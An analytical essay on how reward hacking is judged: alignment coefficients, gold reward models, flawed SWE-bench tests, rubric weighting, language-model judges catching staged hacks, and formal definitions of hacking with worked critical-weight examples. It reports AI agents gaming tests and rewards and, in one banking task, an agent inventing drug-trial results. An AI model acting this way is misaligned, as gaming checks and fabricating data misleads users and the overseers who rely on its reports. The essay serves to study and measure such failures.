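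Computing the coefficient requires only a ranking, not a true reward function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient.

In an example from the paper, a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, for an expected value of 4. The function ranks this gamble above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

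That score looks respectable, even though a one-in-ten chance of crashing is acceptable under this function. The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. If the researcher had ranked ten options instead of four and the other 44 pairs had agreed, the score would have been 0.96 despite the same mistake.

A perfect coefficient can be misleading too. Suppose the designer changes the value of a crash from −50 to −91. The gamble is now worth 9 − 9.1, or −0.1, so it ranks below staying parked, and the coefficient rises to 1. But the function still ranks driving above parking whenever the chance of a crash is below 9.9%. The ranking included a gamble with a 10% risk of a crash but none with a smaller risk, so it could only show that 10% was too much.

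The coefficient helps people who already have a ranking they trust. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent. The practitioners picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The "domain expert" ranking they were trying to match came from the task score, so it was correct by construction. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could mislead designers if a person's stated preferences don't reflect what that person really thinks.

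Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used human judgments instead. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander, and 11 other practitioners tried to set eight reward weights to match a sample of these judgments. Landers trained with the resulting reward functions touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the coefficient and 20% if they hadn't. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Both groups could see the total reward for each clip, so the coefficient only summarised information that everyone had.

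The same paper turns the coefficient into a training method that searches for weights directly, and its experiments with the racing game Gran Turismo 7 show how strongly the result depends on the ranking. From comparisons that favoured aggressive driving, the method learned a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions. From comparisons that favoured timid driving, it learned a collision penalty of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. Both functions did what the researchers wanted, but agreement with a ranking supports a reward function as a standard for how a car should drive only to the extent that the ranking itself is sound.

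### Learning weights from imagined outcomes

Knox advises designers to choose a few outcomes that separate success from failure and tune their weights until the resulting function ranks gambles as the designers would. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automated much of this with EARS, a method that learns the weights without running the simulator.

In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from, say, a lockdown policy, discard whatever the simulator can't measure, and write code for the remaining features. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a run.

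In the second stage, the program invents outcomes by drawing a random total for each feature from that feature's guessed range. It then asks a person or a language model to choose between two of them. In the version that treats answers as free of error, the program looks for a pair of outcomes that the sets of weights consistent with the answers so far rank differently, preferring pairs where the difference is large. Each answer rules out some of those sets. This reverses the order of the indifference check, since it narrows down the trade-off first and then derives the weights from it.

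Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared EARS with direct prompting, in which a language model reads a description of the objective and writes the reward function. For EARS, a language model read the same description and answered the comparisons. The table gives the alignment coefficient with the original formula for four of the six objectives, when the model was given the kind of description a careful official or doctor might write.

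| Objective | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose: health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Glucose: treatment cost | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Pandemic: without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic: average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Only the first gap is large. These are averages of three attempts, and direct prompting varied a lot on that objective. The gap was similar (0.21 to 0.84), though, when the description spelled out the formula's trade-offs. On the objective that combines speed, following distance and acceleration, direct prompting did better with the realistic description. No human answered any of the comparisons. The language model may be better at comparing two outcomes than at writing down weights, at least when the trade-off is complicated.

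The scores also come from a favourable set of runs, which the researchers had saved while training a policy on the original formula. A policy trained on the learned function might find behaviour that appears in none of these runs, which is where we would expect reward hacking. The 2025 paper on the coefficient similarly warns that runs from one region of behaviour may not reveal errors in another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose not to train policies on the learned functions because it would have been too expensive.

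The guessed ranges affect which questions EARS can generate. The range for critical illness could be 100 times as wide as the amount that offsets a whole run of the strictest lockdown under the pandemic formula. Two illness totals drawn at random from such a range would be close enough for lockdowns to affect the choice only about 2% of the time. For the other 98% of pairs, anyone who agreed with the formula would choose the outcome with less illness regardless of lockdowns, so the answer would give little information about the exact trade-off. Useful pairs are rare when the range is badly inflated, although the program may still find them because it can draw many pairs with little computation.

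The other assumption is that it is enough to compare outcomes that differ in at most two features. EARS uses only these pairs because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect them to be easier to judge. If the true objective is a weighted sum, this loses nothing, since features that are the same in both outcomes cancel out. But an official might accept a month of lockdown to prevent a hundred critical cases when hospitals are nearly full, and refuse when they are half empty. Because EARS fits a weighted sum, it applies the same trade-off in both situations unless the first stage happens to produce a feature that captures the difference.

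Simple pairs may also distort people's answers. If officials showed the prominence effect when they answered EARS's questions, the program would find weights that fit every answer but still overstated the importance of the more important feature.

### When a function passes

We can make the junction function pass the check by raising its crash penalty. To reach 2,000 km per collision, the estimate for drunk teenagers, the penalty has to rise from 10 to about 180,000. Sober teenagers crash about a thirty-seventh as often, by the estimate Knox and colleagues use, so matching them takes a penalty of nearly 7 million. The designer also has to make sure the learning algorithm doesn't clip these penalties. Knox lists clipping as a pitfall, and an algorithm that limits every reward to between −1 and 1 would make a crash exactly as bad as reaching the destination is good.

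The repaired function still gives every collision the same penalty, whether it scrapes a bumper or kills a pedestrian. A car could meet the target for kilometres per collision by having fewer minor accidents and more fatal ones. Someone could add checks for severity and for comfort against time, but each check would test only one trade-off. The pandemic formula, for example, has a defensible exchange rate between illness and lockdowns but an absurd one for political cost.

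These checks work best when people agree on the answer before anyone does the arithmetic. For example, we can reject a function that ranks a guaranteed crash above a parked car without surveying anyone. As the trade-offs become less extreme, it gets harder to tell whether the calculated number is wrong.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, which would at least let designers use figures from outside the experiment. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, and ignoring every other cost, a trip worth $20 to its passenger is worth making as long as fewer than one such trip in 580,000 kills someone. A passenger, a pedestrian and a taxi company could all reasonably want a different threshold, though this one isn't obviously absurd.

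## Tests, rubrics and stated intent as references for language models

A driving reward has only a few attributes, so Knox and colleagues could work out by hand how often it would let a car crash. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good essay, bug fix or merger model, so researchers who suspect a language model of reward hacking compare its training score with a larger reward model's score, a set of hidden tests, a rubric, or someone's judgment of what the user wanted. All of these depend on someone's choice of which qualities to include and how to weight them, but those choices are harder to see than in a printed formula.

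### Gold reward models

When a proxy is a reward model trained on human preferences, the obvious reference is more human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a policy can optimise such a proxy before its answers get worse. Asking people would have been very expensive, because the effects are small and had to be measured at many points, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", as the reference. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels.

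They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gold score, set to 0 for the original policy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and returns to 0 at α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

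Comparing a proxy with the gold model is a good way to study how the proxy departs from the source of its labels. The gold model produced every label, so it is the right reference for that purpose whether or not people would agree with it.

Later researchers also relied on the convenience of a gold model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used one with 70 billion parameters to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) defined reward hacking in reinforcement learning as a policy gaining on the proxy but doing worse on a "more reliable, human-aligned golden reward model".

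Their gold model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a different preference dataset from the proxies. If the gold and proxy scores diverge, the proxy may be wrong, or the people who labelled the two datasets may have had different tastes. Gao and colleagues' design rules out the second explanation. Size alone is also not enough to decide which model to trust, since Zhang and colleagues report that their training method enabled a 7-billion-parameter reward model to outperform a 70-billion-parameter one.

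Some of Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot results deserve more trust than others, because a policy could also hack the gold model they used. The baseline policy scored 16.37 on the gold model, a policy trained on the proxy without restraint scored 9.16, and their best restrained policy scored 16.94. The fall of about 7 points is convincing, partly because heavy optimisation of a learned reward eventually produces nonsense, which anyone can check for by reading the answers.

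The gain of 0.57 is harder to interpret. It is large compared with the variation between training runs, so noise is less of a concern than the possibility that the proxy and the gold model may share mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models learn to favour features that often won approval in their training data, such as an authoritative tone. If both models favour that tone, a policy whose answers merely sound more confident will score higher on both, and this will register as an improvement in the experiment.

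### Hidden tests

Code seems to offer a firmer reference because a computer can run it. In SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests of the fix, as well as tests that check whether anything else has broken. A solution that fails any test fails the problem, so nobody has to decide how much weight each test gets.

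However, the programmers who wrote these tests were checking one particular fix, not defining what every correct fix must do. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the resulting flaws by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the problems still had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

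In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution could do without. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A solution that does the same job under another name fails before the tests check its behavior. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One fix to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues, but the description included only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

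The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, where we would expect flawed tests to be more common. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more.

These flaws can also favor a model that remembers the original fix over one that solves the stated problem from scratch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for the web framework Django.

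OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

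### What a maintainer would merge

Instead of relying on tests, researchers can ask a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, whether they would accept a change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. After an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

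METR also checked whether the tests rejected acceptable changes, and found that they had done so for only 1 of 27 issues. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model often failed, and because METR's check was small. A flawed test also has no effect until someone submits a correct solution that it excludes.

The maintainers' own standard was somewhat unstable. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR allows for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. If we read the result as the share of good changes, the correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted one in ten bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's changes were good.

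Some of the inconsistency may have arisen because the issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. Even so, one maintainer's rejection of a change is weak evidence that the change was bad.

The coding company Cognition tried to make this kind of judgment more reliable. Lu, Pan and colleagues explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria and deciding which were "blockers", the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

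Lu and colleagues took precautions against the flaws in SWE-bench. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names a solution uses. Each task's author also tries to write a valid solution that fails the tests and a lazy one that passes them.

One of their tasks is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints every warning in a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The output is the same, but the change fails a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if someone later altered the function. If the maintainer had instead made this an ordinary criterion with a weight of 10%, a solution that met all the others would score 90%. As a blocker, it reduces the score to 0, so the choice of blockers can affect the score far more than the weights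 do.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers than the earlier version, and the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found subtle problems in the original. The standard is therefore stricter than everyday review. That makes sense for measuring quality, but a model that fails it has not necessarily gamed anything, any more than the programmers who wrote the original changes had.

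### How rubrics add up points

Rubrics extend this approach to work that no program can test. A rubric lists criteria, and a judge, usually a language model, marks each one as met or not. The score is normally the points earned divided by the points available. This is the additive model again, with each attribute scored 0 or 1.

HealthBench, a well-known example, has 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, notes that strong average scores on it can hide dangerous weaknesses in emergencies. *BankerToolBench* (2026) uses rubrics for 100 tasks typical of junior investment bankers. At least four bankers worked on each task and had to agree on the criteria and their weights, which were 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. The rubrics grew to more than 100 criteria as the bankers kept finding details that mattered.

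A long rubric limits how much any one criterion can count. In a rubric with 100 criteria, a ten-point criterion is worth at most 10/109 of the total, or 9.2%, even if every other criterion gets only one point. A response that fails only that criterion keeps at least 90.8% of the score, even if the failure makes it useless. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring this problem with failure score retention, the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one criterion that a panel of experts considers essential.

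Serious failures usually lose more points than this because they fail several criteria at once. One task in *BankerToolBench* required an Excel model of a merger. The agent did the calculations in Python and pasted the results into the spreadsheet, so nothing would update if a banker changed the purchase price. The spreadsheet still scored 22 out of 100, although bankers would consider it unusable. If the rubric treated a working model as a blocker, the score would be 0.

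### How much the weights matter

The bankers' weights made little difference to the ranking of models. When the researchers gave every criterion the same weight, only two adjacent models out of nine swapped places. Replacing the weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points with 1, 9, 25 and 100 did not change the ranking. Tripling the weight of one category of criteria at a time at most swapped two models that had originally scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

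This is reassuring for comparisons between general-purpose models, because a model that does better on one criterion may well do better on most of the others. It is less reassuring about a policy trained on the rubric, which could improve on the easy criteria while neglecting the rest.

The test also varied some weights only slightly. In a sample of 13 tasks, 466 of the 1,356 criteria were about presentation and readiness for clients and 11 were about risk and compliance, an imbalance that resembles the splitting bias. If we count criteria and ignore their points, tripling the weight on risk raises its share from 0.8% to 2.4%. A bank that thought risk deserved 20% would learn little from this.

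*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of weights more directly by keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. In its example of the danger of equal weights, a wrong answer about the capital of France can score higher than a plain "Paris" if it has a heading and a friendly closing, because two criteria about style outweigh one about correctness.

Their remedy is to ask a language model which of two criteria is more important, for every pair and in both orders. If the model picks the same criterion both times, they treat it as more important than the other by a fixed factor. They then calculate the weights as in the analytic hierarchy process. The table shows how often the higher-scoring of two answers was also the one labeled as preferred.

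| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned directly by a model | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

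The pairwise method improved accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio separately for each benchmark, which may make the method look slightly better than it is, although every ratio they tried from 2 upwards worked about as well. A poor judge can lower accuracy more than poor weights can. On the precise-instructions benchmark with equal weights, accuracy was 64.7% when the small model GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria and between 71.9% and 73.4% when four other models did.

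The splitting bias found in human weighting clearly carries over to rubrics, though not every such finding does, because overlapping criteria give repeated credit for the same thing. Reducing the weight of criteria that tend to be met together raised accuracy on ResearchQA to 61.0%, even without considering which criteria are important.

Range is less of a problem for pass-or-fail criteria in one respect, because their scale doesn't change when another answer is added to the comparison. But failures vary in severity. One banking criterion requires an earnings-per-share figure to be within five cents of the right answer, and missing by six cents is penalized as much as missing by six dollars. Whoever sets the weight has to imagine a typical failure, and the rubric doesn't record which one they imagined.

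The failures of additivity carry over most directly to rubrics, since adding up scores lets good formatting make up for naming the wrong capital, which it should not. Better weights help, but enough minor criteria can together outweigh even a heavily weighted one. *The Hitchhikers Guide* suggests checking whether the order of the weights matches how essential a panel of experts considers each criterion. That would catch a rubric that gave more weight to a friendly closing than to the right capital, but not one that gave the capital only slightly more.

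### Judging what the user wanted

Researchers can also skip the criteria and ask directly whether the result was what someone wanted, but they disagree about whose wishes count. Wang and colleagues define the true objective as what the developers actually want. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) instead say that a deployed agent hacks a task when the plan that meets the literal specification with the least effort is "one the user would not have accepted". The two definitions can conflict, for example when a user wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse.

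Wang and colleagues also write the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward. This difference is meaningful only if both rewards are on the same scale, but their verbal description of hacking, which is close to the usual one, doesn't depend on the formula.

Belenky and colleagues' definition needs a judge who can tell what the user would have accepted. They report how well language models did this on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at computer tasks. With the alarm set to go off wrongly on 5% of honest runs, the judges caught these shares of the hacks:

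| What the judge could read | Hacks caught |
|---|---|
| Everything, including a prompt that encouraged hacking | 82% |
| The agent's actions and edited reasoning, without that prompt | 62% |
| The agent's actions only | 44% |

Even a judge that catches 62% of hacks would be hard to use where hacking is rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs were hacks, the judge would catch 62 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the other runs, so only about one in nine flagged runs would be a hack.

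The hacks in this collection were also staged. The researchers told the agents to look for exploits, so they did want hacks. The labels instead refer to what an imagined user who had set only the original task would want. An agent that hacks without being told to may write quite different reasoning. Judges did worse when they couldn't see the reasoning, which suggests that they rely partly on what an agent writes about its plans and not only on whether the result would satisfy a user.

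Human judges disagree as well. In *BankerToolBench*, two experienced bankers gave the same verdict on 84.6% of criteria, or 0.69 after adjusting for chance agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A third banker settled the disagreements. The automated judge matched the settled verdicts 88.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% and 85.8% for the two bankers, whose own verdicts helped determine the settled ones.

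That makes the automated judge about as reliable as a banker overall, but its mistakes were unevenly spread across categories. It passed 39.6% of the instruction-following criteria that the bankers had marked as unmet, the highest rate for any category. Ideally this rate would be the lowest, because a broken instruction is the kind of failure that depends least on how anyone weights the criteria.

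### Broken instructions and unstated wishes

Another banking task asked for a table comparing several drugs, including eblasakimab, with footnotes citing specific trials and sources. The agent looked for filings from eblasakimab's maker, found none, and made up the trial results. We can call this a failure without knowing how much the user valued completeness relative to accuracy, because the agent could have left the cells blank and explained why, and no user would prefer invented data to that.

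Instructions still need interpretation. The `LOG_WARNING` task required using the new function for every warning message, and someone has to decide whether that includes the second line of a message. But this is a question about what the words mean, and the answer determines whether the solution followed the instruction.

Some unstated wishes are almost as clear as stated ones. For example, bankers expect a merger model to update when they change the price, and meeting that expectation doesn't interfere with their other aims. When unstated wishes conflict, the reference objective needs to assign weights to them.

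FrontierCode's scope criteria require a change to touch only what it needs to. Cognition also has criteria on "thoroughness", which cover requirements that an agent should be able to infer. If the user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. A maintainer who likes small changes might reasonably want the second fix in a separate submission, so whether leaving it out is a failure depends on how that maintainer weighs a complete fix against a small one.

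The tests for the SymPy problem required fixes for two related issues that the description had left out. OpenAI counted this as a flaw in the benchmark, while Cognition counts some missing fixes as flaws in the solution. Both would say that a hidden requirement is fair only if the agent could reasonably have inferred it, but careful reviewers can disagree about what was reasonable to infer. The user could settle the matter by adding "fix this bug wherever it occurs" to the task, because an agent that fixed only one instance would then have broken an instruction.

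## How a reference objective becomes a verdict of divergence

When no instruction makes clear what the user wanted, a researcher has to compare a policy's scores on the proxy and the reference. Published definitions of reward hacking differ on how to make this comparison, so people who accept the same reference can still disagree about whether a policy has hacked its reward.

### Reversing the order of two policies

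Skalse and colleagues give the most abstract definition. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one score and lowers the other. Only the order of the scores matters, so the reference needs no natural unit, and a tiny reversal counts as much as a huge one.

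Hardly any proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including stochastic ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

The cleaning robot from the first section shows why random policies matter. The reference gives 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy never reverses the order of two fixed cleaning plans. But a robot that cleans only the kitchen with 90% probability, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an expected reward of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the reference. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy and lower on the reference.

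The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that nearly always take the same action in the same situation. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. If the list contains at least two policies that behave differently, every reference has some proxy that is not equivalent to it but never reverses its ranking of any two policies on the list. A researcher comparing ten finished policies is working with a finite list, so the theorem doesn't make every practical comparison suspect.

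Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a pair is hackable. The definition treats the two functions symmetrically, so it also counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high reference score, although training is unlikely to find one. For example, they note that an agent probably won't solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring reversals in which the reference scores differ by less than some small threshold. Choosing this threshold would require a reference with meaningful differences between policies as well as an order.

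The theorem is symmetric and applies to any two reward functions, including two candidate references. If two researchers give the same attributes different weights, they will normally rank some policies in opposite orders. If each trained an agent on their own objective, each could find that the other's agent had hacked its reward.

### Falling below a baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues use two conditions. The proxy must have a positive correlation with the reference over the states and actions that a baseline policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower expected return on the reference than the baseline does:

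J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

This definition requires more of the reference, which must assign a reward to each step so that the researcher can compute the correlation. The researcher must also choose a baseline. Its advantages are that it excludes proxies that nobody would have thought reasonable and lets the proxy and the reference differ by any amount in situations that the baseline never reaches.

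Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a stricter comparison in their work on repairing rewards. They call a proxy misspecified if its best policy scores lower on the reference than the reference's own best policy. By this standard, a reward is misspecified even if it trains a taxi to drive much better than any human, as long as a slightly better taxi was possible.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when the proxy gives some action in some state far more reward than the reference does. This definition doesn't compare policies, and it only makes sense if both rewards use the same numerical scale. Multiplying a positive proxy reward by 1,000 would create reward hacking by this definition, even though the agent's best policy would stay the same.

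A difference between the two rewards need not be harmful, either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of how language models train to prove that some errors in a proxy have almost no effect and others help. Overrating an answer that a language model almost never gives barely changes what it learns. Underrating a half-right answer can speed up learning if the language model is much more likely to give that answer than a fully right one, because it may otherwise get stuck on the half-right answer for a long time. Researchers therefore have to look at the resulting policy before calling a difference between the two rewards a failure.

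### Measuring how far a policy has fallen

A single baseline can't distinguish a small loss from a disaster. A robot that knocks over a vase has made things worse than if nobody had switched it on, but few people would call this a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore use two fixed points. Baseline value, V∅, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

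V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

where η runs from 0 to 1. If η is 0, anything no better than the baseline qualifies. If η is 1, the agent must have undone all the benefits that set the baseline apart from an arbitrary state of the world.

One example is the game Minecraft, in which people gradually build a city out of blocks. Filling the map with random blocks would destroy the city, though it would be very unlikely to produce the city the designer most detests. In a second example, a small grid, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from a good starting point and 3.7 from improvements that people would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 has lost half of the difference between the two values, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

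Unusually, Marklund and colleagues treat the reference as uncertain. They assume the designer could write it down with enough time but hasn't yet, and they average all the values over the references the designer might eventually write. This is realistic for most projects, but the average requires the candidate references to share a common scale. Multiplying every value in one candidate by 100 wouldn't change the preferences it represents, but it could make that candidate dominate the average.

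The orthogonal value also depends on the programming language, because the definition uses the distribution of events with the shortest program. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the best possible city has the shortest description. They consider such languages pathological and expect any common language to give a similar result for Minecraft.

### The weight at which the verdict changes

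Most claims of reward hacking compare a policy with a baseline on a weighted sum, so we can calculate which weights support the claim. Suppose a taxi trained only for speed scores 0.9 on speed and 0.3 on comfort, while ordinary human driving scores 0.6 and 0.7. If speed has weight k and comfort has 1 − k, the two are equal when

0.9k + 0.3(1 − k) = 0.6k + 0.7(1 − k)

The taxi gains 0.3 on speed and loses 0.4 on comfort, so the critical weight is 0.4/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.57.

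| Weight on speed | Trained taxi | Human driving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Hacked |
| 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Equal |
| 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 | Improved |

A researcher who reports only the result at a weight of 0.50 omits the most useful fact, that the verdict would change at 0.57. Two standard ways of asking passengers about their preferences could easily give weights of 0.50 and 0.62.

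The critical weight can't be interpreted without the ranges, so it is better to convert it into natural units. If speed covers a range of 40 minutes and comfort a range of 10 hard brakes, the trained taxi saves 12 minutes and adds 4 hard brakes compared with the human driver. It is worse than the human driver if passengers mind one hard brake more than three extra minutes of travel. Readers can compare this threshold with their own experience, and changing the ranges doesn't affect it.

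The correlation condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition adds a lower limit on k, the weight on speed. Suppose that in ordinary driving, the speed and comfort scores vary equally from moment to moment and have a correlation of −0.8, because fast stretches tend to be rough. The covariance between speed and the reference is then proportional to k − 0.8(1 − k), which is positive only if k is above 0.44. Below that, speed isn't a proxy for the reference, so the taxi has hacked its reward only if k is between 0.44 and 0.57.

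Someone who cares mostly about comfort would say that rewarding speed was a mistake, rather than a reasonable measure that broke down under optimisation. But their ride is just as rough, so a researcher who wants to know whether passengers are worse off should look only at the comparison with the baseline.

A different combination rule can remove the critical weight. If passengers judge a trip by the lower of its two scores, the taxi gets 0.3 and the human driver gets 0.6, so the taxi is worse whatever the weights are.

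### One training run, several verdicts

Li and colleagues derive a critical weight for language models that earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. In their mathematical model, a language model can aim for either brevity or correctness. Aiming for brevity always earns the brevity reward, and the answer is also correct with probability η. Aiming for correctness earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ, which is higher for easier problems.

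If the training reward is the sum of the two, aiming for brevity earns a higher average reward whenever η and ρ are below 1. Li and colleagues prove that in this case an idealised version of GRPO, a popular training method, eventually makes the model always aim for brevity, even if it mostly aimed for correctness at the start.

Whether this drift is reward hacking depends on the reference. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If the reference gives correctness a weight of w and brevity 1 − w, then aiming for correctness is better by

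(1 − η)[ρw − (1 − w)]

The drift is therefore hacking only if w is above 1/(1 + ρ).

| Chance of a correct but long answer, ρ | Critical weight on correctness |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |

In the paper's example, η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and correctness has a weight of 0.9. Aiming for brevity scores 0.19 on the reference and aiming for correctness scores 0.83, so a model that aims for brevity has clearly hacked its reward. On a harder problem with a ρ of 0.1, the scores would be 0.19 and 0.18, so aiming for brevity would be slightly better. Under the same reference, switching from correctness to brevity can therefore be a failure on easy questions and a sensible choice on hard ones.

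Li and colleagues also trained real models on difficult mathematics problems. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. An answer counted as short if it had fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training reward | Problems solved at least once in four attempts | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
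| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness, plus brevity if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

The model trained on the sum stopped working out solutions and guessed instead. It solved about a third as many problems as the model trained on correctness alone, which Li and colleagues reasonably treat as a collapse. But it also solved almost three times as many as the original model. If we use the original model as the baseline, as researchers often do for chatbots, this isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even if correctness is the only objective. Someone who wanted only answers both correct and short would prefer the guessing model to the one trained on correctness.

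The last row uses a reward that counts brevity only when the answer is correct. This is probably closer to what people want, since a short wrong answer is rarely much use. If the reference also has this form, guessing is worse in the mathematical model for every positive ρ, however much weight brevity has. The researcher still has to choose a combination rule, but considering what brevity is for may settle that more easily than debating whether correctness deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7.

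### When weights hardly matter

The main reply to all this is that weights rarely make much difference. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that an equally weighted sum of attributes predicts outcomes such as students' grades nearly as well as one with the best possible weights, as long as each attribute counts in the right direction. Decision analysts call this kind of result the flat maximum. Near the best weights, performance changes so slowly that even a fairly large error in the weights reduces it only slightly.

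We can see when this works by calculating how closely two weighted sums agree. Suppose the options vary equally on two attributes. The table gives the correlation between the total scores that different weights produce.

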